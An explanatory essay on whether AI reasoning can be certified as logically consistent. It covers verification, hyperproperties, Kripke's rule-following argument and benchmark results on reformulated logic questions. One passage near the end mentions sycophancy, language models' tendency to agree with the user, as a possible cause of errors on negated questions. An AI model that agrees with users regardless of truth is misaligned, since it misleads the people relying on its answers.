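# Whether the reasoning of learned AI systems can be certified as stable and auditable

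## What there is to certify, and what a certificate claims

Certifying the reasoning of an AI system means establishing, in a form that an outsider can check, that the system draws its conclusions by consistent rules and keeps to them. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules down, and an examiner can read them, test them and sometimes prove theorems about them. Learned systems have no such written rules. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets automatically until the outputs fit a body of examples. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the common view of such networks as programs that emerge from data, with no human directing how they do the computation. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots,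 gets its way of drawing conclusions from training on text.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, go through the steps. The model takes the text so far, its context, and passes it through many layers of arithmetic. An operation called attention mixes information between positions in the text, so that the numbers at the last position come to reflect everything before it. The result at that position is a list of numbers, h. For each token i in the vocabulary the model also holds a list of the same length, wᵢ, which training has fixed. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and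 adds a constant:

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

The outcome is a raw score for every possible next token. These scores (logits, in the field's jargon) can be negative and need not add up to one, so a further function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a customer-service system has four possible next tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the leading token's probability to 0.869, and a temperature of 2 reduces it to 0.453.

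A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The decoder appends this token to the context and the whole calculation repeats for the next one, so an answer of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of rounds.

Under controlled conditions, the only random step is sampling from the model's probabilities. With the same weights, text and numerical environment, the model computes the same probabilities, and greedy decoding then gives the same answer. In a commercial service, the probabilities themselves can change without the user seeing it. Hydari and Iqbal list the batching of requests, low-level numerical routines and changes of model version among the causes. A statement about "the model's answer" is therefore exact only if it specifies the decoder, its settings and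 the model version.

This procedure contains multiplications and additions, using numbers set by training, but no line such as "from P, and if P then Q, conclude Q". Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that the network follows a precise sequence of instructions, which makes it open to mathematical analysis in principle. But reading the instructions does not reveal what they achieve. Bollig compares two tiny networks with the same structure. One has weights of 1, −1 and 0, and a little algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, so it seems to approximate the first. But for −5 and −3 it returns 0.07, when the larger number is −3. That network has nine weights, while a large language model has billions.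 Nobody wrote a rule into such a system, and philosophers disagree about what it would take for it to follow one at all.

### One answer, one reasoning trace, one system

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, test models on families of questions that differ in form and agree in logic. One family, slightly reworded here, concerns rain:

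- Base form: If it rains, the ground is wet. It rains. Is the ground wet?
- Double-negated form: If it rains, the ground is wet. It rains. Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?
- Contrapositive form: If the ground is not wet, it does not rain. It rains. Is the ground wet?

The right answer is "Yes" each time. The contrapositive of "if P then Q" is "if not Q then not P", and in classical logic the two are true in exactly the same circumstances. The base form takes one step to answer, while the contrapositive form needs a longer argument: if the ground were not wet, it would not be raining; but it is raining, so the ground is wet. Gu and Chen also ask "Is the ground not wet?", where the right answer becomes "No". Logical invariance therefore means that the answers to equivalent questions match once such reversals are taken into account, even if the words differ.

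Someone who wants to certify a model's handling of this example could have three different things in mind.

The narrowest thing to certify is the answer. Anyone can confirm the "Yes" without using the model by listing the four combinations of rain or no rain with wet or dry ground and ruling out those that contradict the premises, which leaves only rain with wet ground. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes something similar for AI systems that act on their own. Where feasible, a consequential action would carry a short cryptographic proof that it meets a formally stated requirement. Each proof would cover only the action it accompanies.

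A reasoning trace is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The trace is valid if each step follows from what came before, which a checker can test, and faithful if those steps are what led the model to its answer. A trace can be valid without being faithful. For example, a model could write out the textbook derivation but answer "Yes" because "Yes" is the more common reply to questions of that form.

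A certificate can also cover the system itself, meaning the weights together with the decoder, its settings, the standing instructions and the surrounding software. A claim about the system extends to questions nobody has asked yet, which is what a buyer or regulator usually cares about. Certifying a thousand individual answers does not establish such a claim, because it covers only those thousand cases.

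An alternative to certifying the system is to require a proof with every output and have a checker reject any output whose proof fails. The system's inner workings then matter much less. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues for this approach, in which a powerful AI finds the proofs and people need to understand only the specification and a proof verifier, which might be a few hundred lines of code. The approach is attractive where the requirement can be stated formally. It does not help when nobody can write down what makes an answer correct, and it does not show that the system reasons consistently, only that the accepted outputs met the specification.

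### Specification, verifier, certificate, audit

A specification is an exact statement of the property to check, including the inputs it covers. Writing one is often the hard part. Bollig gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of animals. It should label dogs as dogs, but it is very difficult to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. Other requirements are easier to state exactly. For example, small changes to a picture should not change its label, and a loan decision should not depend on the applicant's gender. Consistency is also easier to specify, because one can require two answers to match without saying what the right answer is.

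Most verification tools expect a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, and ask whether Q holds for the output whenever P holds for the input:

for every x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

A counterexample is an input that satisfies P and whose output violates Q. The field's oldest benchmark is a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One requirement is that the network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

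A sound verifier never declares a false property proved, though it may give up or fail to confirm a true one. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) also require their verifier to confirm every true property and always finish. A verifier that is sound in theory can still be unsound in practice. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, warn that verifiers are complex and that bugs can make them unsound, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) adds numerical imprecision as a cause. Verifying a mature verifier directly would be nearly infeasible, so researchers have it output a proof that a much simpler program checks. A gap remains even then because, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, the mathematics often concerns a translated copy of the network that computes with exact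 real numbers, while the deployed network rounds.

The word "certificate" is used in both commerce and mathematics. ISO's *conformity assessment* page defines certification as written assurance by an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry that reproduces wording from ISO/IEC 17000:2020, notes that a statement of conformity does not by itself give a legal guarantee. In mathematics, a certificate is a proof object that a checker can verify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) also allows a probabilistic bound, always relative to a specification and a model of the world in which the system acts. All these uses involve a checkable statement that a named system meets a specification under stated conditions, which is what "certificate" means here.

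Each part of that definition can fail separately. The named system may not be the one in use, which is why *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses cryptographic methods for confirming that the model serving a user has the same weights an auditor examined. The specification may not capture what people wanted; *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* states that its proofs establish only the encoded formal condition, and leaves that gap to governance and risk management. The conditions also stop holding whenever the developer changes the model or the software around it.

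An audit is an examination by someone other than the developer, against stated criteria. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding version for the most capable systems, in which auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information would verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices. Because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, Brundage and colleagues want findings to come with explicit assumptions and to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. An audit may end in a certificate. It may also correctly find that a company followed its testing procedure and still establish nothing about how the model reasons.

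### Why consistency takes at least two runs

Suppose a model answers "No" to the base form of the rain question. The answer is wrong, but there is no inconsistency so far; if the model also says "No" to the other two forms, it is perfectly consistent. Suppose instead that it says "Yes". That does not show consistency either, because the contrapositive form may still get a "No". A single run can neither establish the property nor break it. Consistency is a relational property, one that compares runs:

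for all questions q and q′: if q and q′ are equivalent, then answer(q) matches answer(q′)

For decades, computer scientists have studied requirements that relate multiple executions of a system. Since 2008 they have called these hyperproperties, a term that Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, traces to Clarkson and Schneider. In the standard example, from security, a system keeps a secret if an outside observer sees the same outputs whatever the secret is. A single execution cannot reveal whether this holds. Boetius and Leue point out that running a neural network on one altered copy of a fixed picture with a known label can expose a failure, but if the requirement covers arbitrary pairs of similar pictures, only a pair can be a counterexample.

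An answer key lets us judge runs one at a time again, but it changes the property being measured. Gu and Chen count a family of five questions as consistent only if the model gets all five right, so a model that is steadily wrong about the rain would fail their measure but satisfy the relational one.

Proofs must also cover pairs of inputs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses self-composition, which treats two copies of the network as one larger network that takes a pair of inputs. The verifier then looks for a pair with conflicting outputs. Requiring the same label for "similar" inputs creates a further problem. If every two neighbouring inputs must get the same label, then so must any two inputs connected by a chain of small steps, and the network ends up giving everything one label. The paper avoids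 this by applying the requirement only where the network's confidence is high for at least one of the two inputs. Logical equivalence does not cause this problem, because every question in a chain of equivalent questions is equivalent to the first.

A model's sampled answers can differ even when its probabilities match. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1 on both the base form and the double-negated form, two independent draws, one for each form, will differ 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Anyone specifying consistency therefore has to state whether they are comparing probabilities, most probable answers or sampled answers.

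A log of past conversations is therefore rarely enough for an auditor. Unless the log happens to contain equivalent questions, the auditor needs to run the system again on questions they choose.

### Four strengths of claim

The weakest claim a certificate can make is that the system passed the cases somebody tried. The evidence is a record of prompts, outputs, model version and decoder settings. For the rain example, the record would show that a given version, under greedy decoding, answered "Yes" to all three forms. *Provably safe systems* repeats the usual objection that tests can prove the presence of problems but not their absence. In the case of Bollig's sloppy network, three trials with positive numbers suggest that it finds the maximum, but one with negative numbers refutes this. But if the specification covers only the three rain prompts and the system is deterministic, three runs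 test every case and therefore prove that the system meets the specification, although hardly anybody wants a certificate that narrow.

A statistical claim is that the system rarely fails on inputs from a stated distribution. Testing it requires drawing inputs at random from that distribution, marking the results by a rule, and counting the failures. For example, a program could replace "it rains" and "the ground is wet" with randomly chosen sentences and produce the three forms for each choice. The claim might then be that, with 95 percent confidence, the answers fail to match in at most one triple in a hundred, and 299 independent draws without a mismatch would support it. The bound applies only to the distribution that program produces, so it does not cover questions from a law office, which follow a different one. Even within the program's distribution, the failures that the bound permits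 could all concern one subject.

A proof that covers every input in a region allows no failures there. The region might be all pictures within a small distance of a given one. For the rain example, it might be every prompt made by putting two different sentences from a list of 1,000 into the three forms. That makes 999,000 ordered pairs and about three million prompts, few enough to run them all under greedy decoding in a fixed numerical environment. Larger or continuous regions require a sound verifier that analyzes the weights. The proof guarantees nothing about inputs outside the region, whereas a statistical bound may cover a much wider range of inputs but allow some errors among them.

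The strongest claim is that, for every possible input, equivalent questions get matching answers, whatever their subject or wording. Testing every input is infeasible, since by Hydari and Iqbal's count a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. The evidence would have to be a proof about pairs of inputs, derived from the model's weights. The specification would also have to cover every input, including gibberish. Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs that a network will never receive in operation, but in most cases those inputs are not precisely defined.

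For language, the specification would also have to settle which questions count as equivalent, and this is not straightforward even in the rain example. In a logic textbook, "if it rains, the ground is wet" admits no exceptions and is equivalent to its contrapositive. In conversation it is more like a rule of thumb, with exceptions such as ground covered by a tarpaulin, and the contrapositive of a rule of thumb does not always hold.

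## What a consistent logical core could be

A logical core is a single set of inference rules that a system would follow whatever the subject, wording or setting. The claim that a language model has one can be about its answers, its dispositions or its internal workings, and good evidence for one version of the claim may be poor evidence for another.

A model's answers obey the constraints of logic if, for example, it never accepts "it rains" and "if it rains, the ground is wet" while denying "the ground is wet". Logicians call the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" modus ponens. An examiner can check the answers from a list of questions and replies. A stronger claim is that the model is disposed to answer consistently, which also covers questions nobody has asked. For example, a model can be disposed to answer consistently about maritime law even if no user ever brings it up. A still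 stronger claim is that the model uses the same internal procedure to derive "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", whatever P and Q are about.

A very short program can answer consistently without reasoning. The base, double-negated and contrapositive forms of the rain question all have the answer "Yes", so a program that always prints "Yes" gets them right for any pair of sentences. It fails on the further form "Is the ground not wet?", where the right answer is "No", but a slightly longer program gets that right too by printing "No" whenever the final question contains exactly one "not". Neither program uses the premises, so if the second premise becomes "It does not rain", both still print "Yes" to "Is the ground wet?", although nothing now follows about the ground.

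A system can also have the right dispositions without a general procedure. It might have a separate, correct routine for every subject, such as one for weather and another for contracts. No list of answers would distinguish it from a system with a single routine for all subjects. The difference would appear when the developer retrained it, because a change could damage the contracts routine and leave the weather routine intact.

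People do not reason by form alone either. They judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Many accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers", although an argument of the same form would prove that cats are flowers. In Peter Wason's card puzzle, participants choose which of four cards they must turn over to check a rule of the form "if P then Q". Most choose wrongly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most choose correctly when it is about the minimum age for drinking alcohol. Despite these content effects, people reason well about familiar matters, and a learned system might too. But its success on one subject would then be weak evidence that it reasons well about another.

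### A rule that changes at a certain length

Suppose an examiner ignores content and asks only whether a system follows modus ponens. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains an argument that no fact could make it true that the system does. Kripke's example is addition. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 calculates 68 + 57 as 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact makes it true that she meant plus.

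The logical counterpart is a rule that matches modus ponens up to some length of prompt and departs from it beyond. Let N be the length, in tokens, of the longest prompt anyone has given the system. The cutoff rule is then:

from "P" and "if P then Q", conclude Q if the prompt has at most N tokens, and not-Q if it has more

Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, reduces the sceptical argument to two premises and a conclusion. With the first premise spelled out and the cutoff rule put in place of quus, it runs:

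1. Every answer the system has given fits both modus ponens and the cutoff rule, so its past answers do not determine which one it follows.
2. No other fact about the system determines this either.
3. If no fact about the system determines that it follows modus ponens rather than the cutoff rule, then it is not true that it does.
4. Therefore it is not true that the system follows modus ponens rather than the cutoff rule.

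Most of the argument supports the second premise. Kripke examines at least ten candidate facts, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two demands he makes of each. The fact must pick out one rule from its rivals, and it must show why a particular new answer is the one the person *ought* to give.

The sceptic grants perfect memory and full access to every fact about the person's mind and behaviour, and still claims that none of those facts settles the matter, so his complaint is not about lack of evidence. The first premise alone creates a more ordinary problem for an examiner of AI systems, which is that a finite record of tests fits many rules. The two rules agree on all prompts of at most N tokens, so a certificate restricted to those prompts avoids the problem, but any certificate that also covers longer prompts does not.

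### Dispositions, simplicity and mechanism

The most discussed reply is that a system follows modus ponens if it *would* give the modus ponens answer to longer prompts. This reply is easier to defend for language models than for people. With fixed weights, greedy decoding and a fixed numerical environment, a model has a definite answer to every prompt it can take in, so there is a fact about whether it would switch to not-Q at N + 1 tokens. An examiner can check any particular prompt by running it.

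But a system's dispositions cover only finitely many cases. A person would die before taking in a large enough number, and a model can process only so much text. The sceptic therefore moves the cutoff to that limit, so that the two rules agree on every question the system could answer. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replies that we readily extend dispositions beyond what can happen. For example, we say a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay on the way there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives Paul Boghossian's answer, which seems right. The glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, but a person able to add such large numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but we don't conclude that she has the potential to be world champion.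 Similarly, a model altered to accept longer prompts is a different system from the one being examined.

Dispositions also include mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix the rule, she is correctly following some other rule rather than adding badly. By the same reasoning, a model that got every contrapositive wrong would be flawlessly following an odd logic. Jared Warren proposes to count only the answers a person stably gives in normal conditions, when not drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that infinitely many deviant functions remain, and that it is hard to see how a description of normal conditions could exclude them all without mentioning that the person means addition. Kripke's chief complaint, which is more general, is that facts about what someone will answer do not determine what she should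 answer, as a rule does.

Simplicity might seem to favor modus ponens over the cutoff rule, which takes an extra clause to state. According to *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016), Kripke replies that nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting. David Lewis tried to avoid this problem by appealing to similarities in nature rather than in our descriptions. On his view, instances of adding are alike in a way that instances of quadding are not, so adding is the more eligible thing to mean. Boghossian sees no notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions, and Burgess can respond to Lewis's view only with disbelief.

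An examiner could set the metaphysics aside and use simplicity only to judge which hypothesis is likelier. That is reasonable in much of science, but less safe with trained networks, because training may not produce the rule that is shortest in English. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, plotted models' accuracy at addition against the length of the answer. Accuracy was nearly perfect at the lengths seen in training and collapsed beyond them. They also tried six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range, some considerably, but none removed the collapse.

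Barman and colleagues argue that a system that has the addition rule should also add longer numbers correctly, or at least get worse gradually as it runs short of memory and precision. A sudden collapse suggests to them that the model learned something tied to its training examples. That is plausible, but it doesn't necessarily follow. They also cite research in which success on longer sums depends heavily on how the network represents the position of each digit. A fault in that representation could make the answer wrong even if the part of the network that adds worked correctly. Someone then has to decide whether the model follows a different rule or follows the addition rule and makes errors.

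Researchers look for the parts of a network, called circuits, that carry out particular computations, but looking inside does not settle which rule the network follows. Kripke made the general argument about machines in a 1984 lecture that Burgess reconstructs from a transcript. Every physical machine malfunctions now and then and eventually breaks down, so none gives the right product for every pair of numbers. A calculator's actual outputs also fit "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. We can't rule out nultiplication by asking what the machine would do if it never malfunctioned, because malfunctioning means failing to do what the machine is supposed to do, and that depends on the program we take it to be running. If a memory fault turns a model's "Yes" into "No", the same physical event counts as an error under modus ponens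 and as correct operation under a rule with an exception at that point.

Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) describes this as a circle in which we need to idealize the machine's behaviour to know which function it computes, and we need to know the function to idealize the behaviour. But Stabler's *Kripke on functionalism and automata* defends the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function against the charge of circularity.

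For an ordinary machine, the designer's intentions determine what counts as a malfunction. A calculator that prints 5 for 68 + 57 is broken because its makers built it to add. The developers of a learned system intended its outputs to fit the training examples, and perhaps to be logical, but they did not choose the procedure inside. Their intentions can make a wrong answer an error, but they don't determine which rule the network was following when it gave that answer.

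Inspection could still expose a component that measures the length of the prompt and reverses the answer, or show that a program never uses the premises, but it cannot supply the standard by which a departure counts as an error. For a certificate, that standard comes from the specification. The examiner stipulates modus ponens in advance and then checks whether the system conforms to it. In doing so, the examiner gives up the claim that the system itself follows modus ponens in Kripke's demanding sense. This is a smaller loss than it may seem, because Kripke's argument applies equally to people and pocket calculators and so gives no special reason to distrust learned systems.

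Kripke's own solution takes a community's answers as the standard. We may say that someone means plus if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes from this that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a shared practice in which others evaluate, correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues add that testing compares a model only with a benchmark, a frozen set of judgments about fixed cases, and that a practice of correction does not settle what ability produces the correct answers. If rule-following does depend on a shared practice, studying the weights alone could not certify that a model follows a rule, though it could still certify that the model's answers conform to one.

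### Stating a rule and applying it

A developer might try to give a model a logical core by writing the rules into its instructions. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), shows why this cannot be the whole of it. Achilles and the Tortoise consider a step from Euclid, reworded here:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal the same third line.
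- (Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, has Achilles write it down, and still does not accept Z. To accept Z, he would also need D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. He accepts D as well, and then needs E. Months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise still does not accept Z.

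Each time, Achilles turns the rule into another premise, but premises yield no conclusion until someone infers one. Weatherson (2009), in *Rules, norms and basic knowledge*, takes the lesson to be that we must distinguish rules of inference from premises. He also notes that Carroll's story settles little about which rules there must be, since it is consistent with there being only one, modus ponens, or many.

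A language model processes the sentence "from P and if P then Q, conclude Q" at the top of a prompt as more text. The sentence may well help, since training on text that contains such sentences can lead a model to act on them, but the weights have to produce that behavior. Barman and colleagues report that explicit descriptions of a rule did not suffice for rule-like generalization in their experiments. A model that recites modus ponens when asked has produced a correct sentence about logic, which is different evidence from a correct inference. Conversely, most people use modus ponens all their lives without being able to state it.

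Boghossian finds a similar regress in the idea of being guided by a rule. If following a rule means inferring from it what to do in the present case, and inference is itself a kind of rule-following, then each application of a rule requires an earlier one. *Reasoning without regress* examines recent attempts to stop such a regress by having the reasoner believe, or otherwise take it, that the premises support the conclusion. It finds none satisfactory and sees a strong initial case for "blind" inference, in which the reasoner passes to the conclusion without any such thought. A learned system's logical core could be blind in this way. It would then contain no stored sentence for an auditor to find, only a regular way of passing from some states to others.

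### How much consistency to ask for

The preface paradox, which David Makinson introduced in 1965, is a reason to doubt that a perfect logical core should remove every contradiction from what a system accepts. A careful author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She also knows that long books contain mistakes, so she says in the preface that some errors surely remain. She therefore believes that at least one of the claims she believes is false. Her beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems entirely reasonable in holding them.

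Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims, and she gives each a probability of 0.999. The probability that all of them are true is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

so the probability that at least one is false is about 0.632. An author who claimed to be sure of the whole book because she was nearly sure of each part would be making a mistake about probability. A model that has answered 1,000 questions is in the same position. If it then says that one of its answers is probably wrong, a specification that forbids every contradiction would count this against it.

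The paradox does not require the claims to be independent, but the probability that they are all true depends on how they are related. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, the claim that a given ticket will lose has a probability of 0.999, but the probability that all 1,000 claims are true is zero. If the claims were instead either all true or all false, the probability that they are all true would be 0.999. So when each claim has a probability of 0.999, the probability that the whole set is true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.999.

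The preface paradox does not justify contradictions among a few confident claims. If n claims cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1. Two contradictory claims therefore cannot both have a probability above one half, and three jointly inconsistent claims cannot all have a probability above two thirds. Jointly inconsistent claims can each have a probability of 0.999 only if there are at least 1,000 of them. A model therefore cannot cite the paradox to justify confidently accepting "it rains", "if it rains, the ground is wet" and "the ground is not wet". The paradox also does not justify assigning different probabilities to logically equivalent statements. A sensible specification can demand logical invariance and forbid contradictions among a few confident claims, without requiring a thousand confident claims to be jointly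 consistent.

Consistency also leaves open how a system should repair a contradiction. Suppose it accepts A, B and "if A and B then C", and then learns that C is false. It has to give up at least one of the three, but logic does not determine which, so two systems could both stay consistent and still disagree about A.

These calculations assume that the model holds claims with some degree of confidence, as the author does. The model's output may be a poor guide to that confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions for treating something inside a language model as a representation of its beliefs. Roughly, the representation should track the truth on matters the model can be expected to get right (accuracy), be logically and probabilistically consistent (coherence), work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and play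 a part in producing the model's output (use).

Coherence is not enough, because many different structures in a network are likely to satisfy, at least approximately, the probabilistic coherence that current methods look for. A researcher could find a consistent pattern that has no influence on what the model says. Uniformity is the condition closest to a logical core, since a representation that works the same way across all subjects would let researchers read off the model's beliefs in subjects they had not yet examined. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a matter of degree and expect actual models to fall between the extremes. They also acknowledge that on many accounts belief requires no internal representation, so someone who attributes beliefs from behaviour alone could reject these conditions.

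### Which logic

So far, "consistent" has meant consistent under classical logic, in which adding premises never removes a conclusion. In the rain example, "the ground is wet" still follows with the tarpaulin added as a premise. A defeasible logic allows for rules of thumb, so the added premise can remove that conclusion. A model that changes its answer when the tarpaulin is mentioned is therefore inconsistent under classical logic but consistent under defeasible logic.

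Probability gives a third standard. Suppose it rains on 90 days out of 100 and the ground is wet on 81 of those days, but dry on the 10 days without rain. "If it rains, the ground is wet" then holds on 90 percent of rainy days. But only 10 of the 19 days with dry ground had no rain, so the contrapositive holds on about 53 percent of them. A model that is confident of the conditional and doubtful about its contrapositive could therefore be reasoning correctly about frequencies while failing a test of logical invariance. Modus ponens also becomes weaker. Rain has a probability of 0.9, and so does wet ground given rain, but wet ground has a probability of only 0.81. Weatherson remarks that modern Bayesians seem to think they need only one rule of inference, conditionalization, which updates probabilities on new evidence. That rule would also be a logical core, though a very different one from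 modus ponens.

Classical logic also poses a problem for large learned systems because every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a specification required a model to accept whatever follows classically from its answers. If the model accepted one contradiction, such as one about the date of a battle, it would be committed to every statement. Paraconsistent logics block that inference, so the contradiction about the battle would not commit the model to arbitrary claims about the weather.

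Users will want different standards of reasoning in different settings. A contract clause may call for classical reasoning, and everyday conversation for defeasible reasoning. Strictly speaking, a system that handled both well would have a single logical core only if that core included a rule for choosing which logic to use in each setting. The specification would then have to state that rule too.

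## Tests of logical consistency

Testing a model for logical invariance requires questions whose correct answers are related in a known way. Examiners usually take a base question, rewrite it in a way that has a predictable effect on the correct answer, and compare the model's answers to the two versions. Software engineers have tested ordinary programs this way since the 1990s and call the method metamorphic testing.

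### From one question to five

The rain questions come from CRTBench, a benchmark of 350 question families. Gu and Chen built each family from a base question and four reformulations, which makes 1,750 questions in all. They used six transformations:

| Transformation | Simple example | Right answer | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrapositive | "If P then Q" becomes "if not Q then not P" | Same | 290 |
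| Double negation | "Is Q true?" becomes "Is it not the case that Q is not true?" | Same | 350 |
| De Morgan | "Not both P and Q" becomes "not P or not Q" | Same | 50 |
| Quantifier rewriting | "All dogs bark" becomes "no dog fails to bark" | Same | 60 |
| Negation flip | "Is Q true?" becomes "Is Q not true?" | "Yes" and "No" swap | 350 |
| Passive voice | "The dog chased the cat" becomes "the cat was chased by the dog" | Same | 300 |

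Models may also answer "Cannot be determined". If that is correct for the base question, it is correct for all the other versions. The passive-voice version is a control because it changes the wording but not the logic. A model that handles the passive version but fails on the contrapositive probably has trouble with the logic rather than with unfamiliar phrasing.

The families fall into seven categories of 50 each: propositional logic, syllogisms, De Morgan's laws, quantifiers ("all", "some", "no"), multi-step inferences, nested negation, and fallacies about conditionals. Gu and Chen generated the questions from templates and checked them by hand, without independent annotators.

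The labels for the rewritten questions are looser than the table suggests. In a family about whether cats are mammals, the "contrapositive" version is whether a claim that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, but the base question contains no conditional to contrapose. In another family, the base question is whether an animal that is a mammal is necessarily a dog, and the answer is "No". Its negation flip should have the answer "Yes", but the version with that label is whether we can rule out that the animal is a dog, and the answer is again "No". The answer key is right in both cases, but a success rate for "contrapositive" or "negation flip" averages over rather different rewritings.

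### Accurate on the base question, inconsistent on the family

In April 2026, Gu and Chen ran five models on the benchmark. They ran two of them again with the reasoning effort set to high, which lets a model reason longer before it answers. Base accuracy is the percentage of base questions a model answered correctly, and family consistency is the percentage of families in which it answered all five versions correctly.

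| Model | Base accuracy | Family consistency | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
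| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

A model can fall short of its base accuracy simply because five questions give it more chances to slip than one. If GPT-5.4-mini had been equally accurate on every version, and its errors had been independent, it would have got all five right in

0.989⁵ ≈ 0.946

of the families. It would then have failed on about 19 families. It actually failed on 139, so chance slips at the base rate explain only a small part of the gap.

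The rest of the gap arises because the reformulations are harder. Multiplying GPT-5.4-mini's rates for the separate transformations and averaging over the seven categories gives about 60 percent, close to what Gu and Chen measured. The model does much better on "if it rains, the ground is wet" than on the contrapositive of that sentence. This does not quite rule out a logical core, because the contrapositive also needs a longer argument, and a system with a single set of rules could make more errors in longer arguments. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives 93.2 percent, which is below its measured consistency of 96.9 percent. Either its errors cluster in a few families or the reformulations were easier for it than the base questions.

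Negated questions can also sound like requests for agreement, as in "Is it not correct that the ground is wet?" *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) connects this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, and uses more neutral pairs such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that". Sycophancy is unlikely to be the main cause of failure on CRTBench. A model that always agreed would fail the negation flips and pass the double negations, but GPT-5.4-mini did better on negation flips (94.6 percent) than on double negations.

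Asking the models to think step by step raised GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency by only 1.4 points and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. Raising the effort setting helped GPT-5.4-mini far more, as the table shows. For GPT-5.4, high effort left the total at 86.6 percent, but consistency on nested negation rose from 50 to 94 percent, while consistency on quantifiers fell from 92 to 20 percent.

### What the measure counts, and the quantifier questions

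Family consistency requires answers to be correct as well as matching, but the correctness requirement makes little difference for GPT-5.4-mini. The model got only four base questions wrong. In at least 135 of its 139 failed families, it therefore answered the base question correctly and another version incorrectly, so its answers did not match on any definition.

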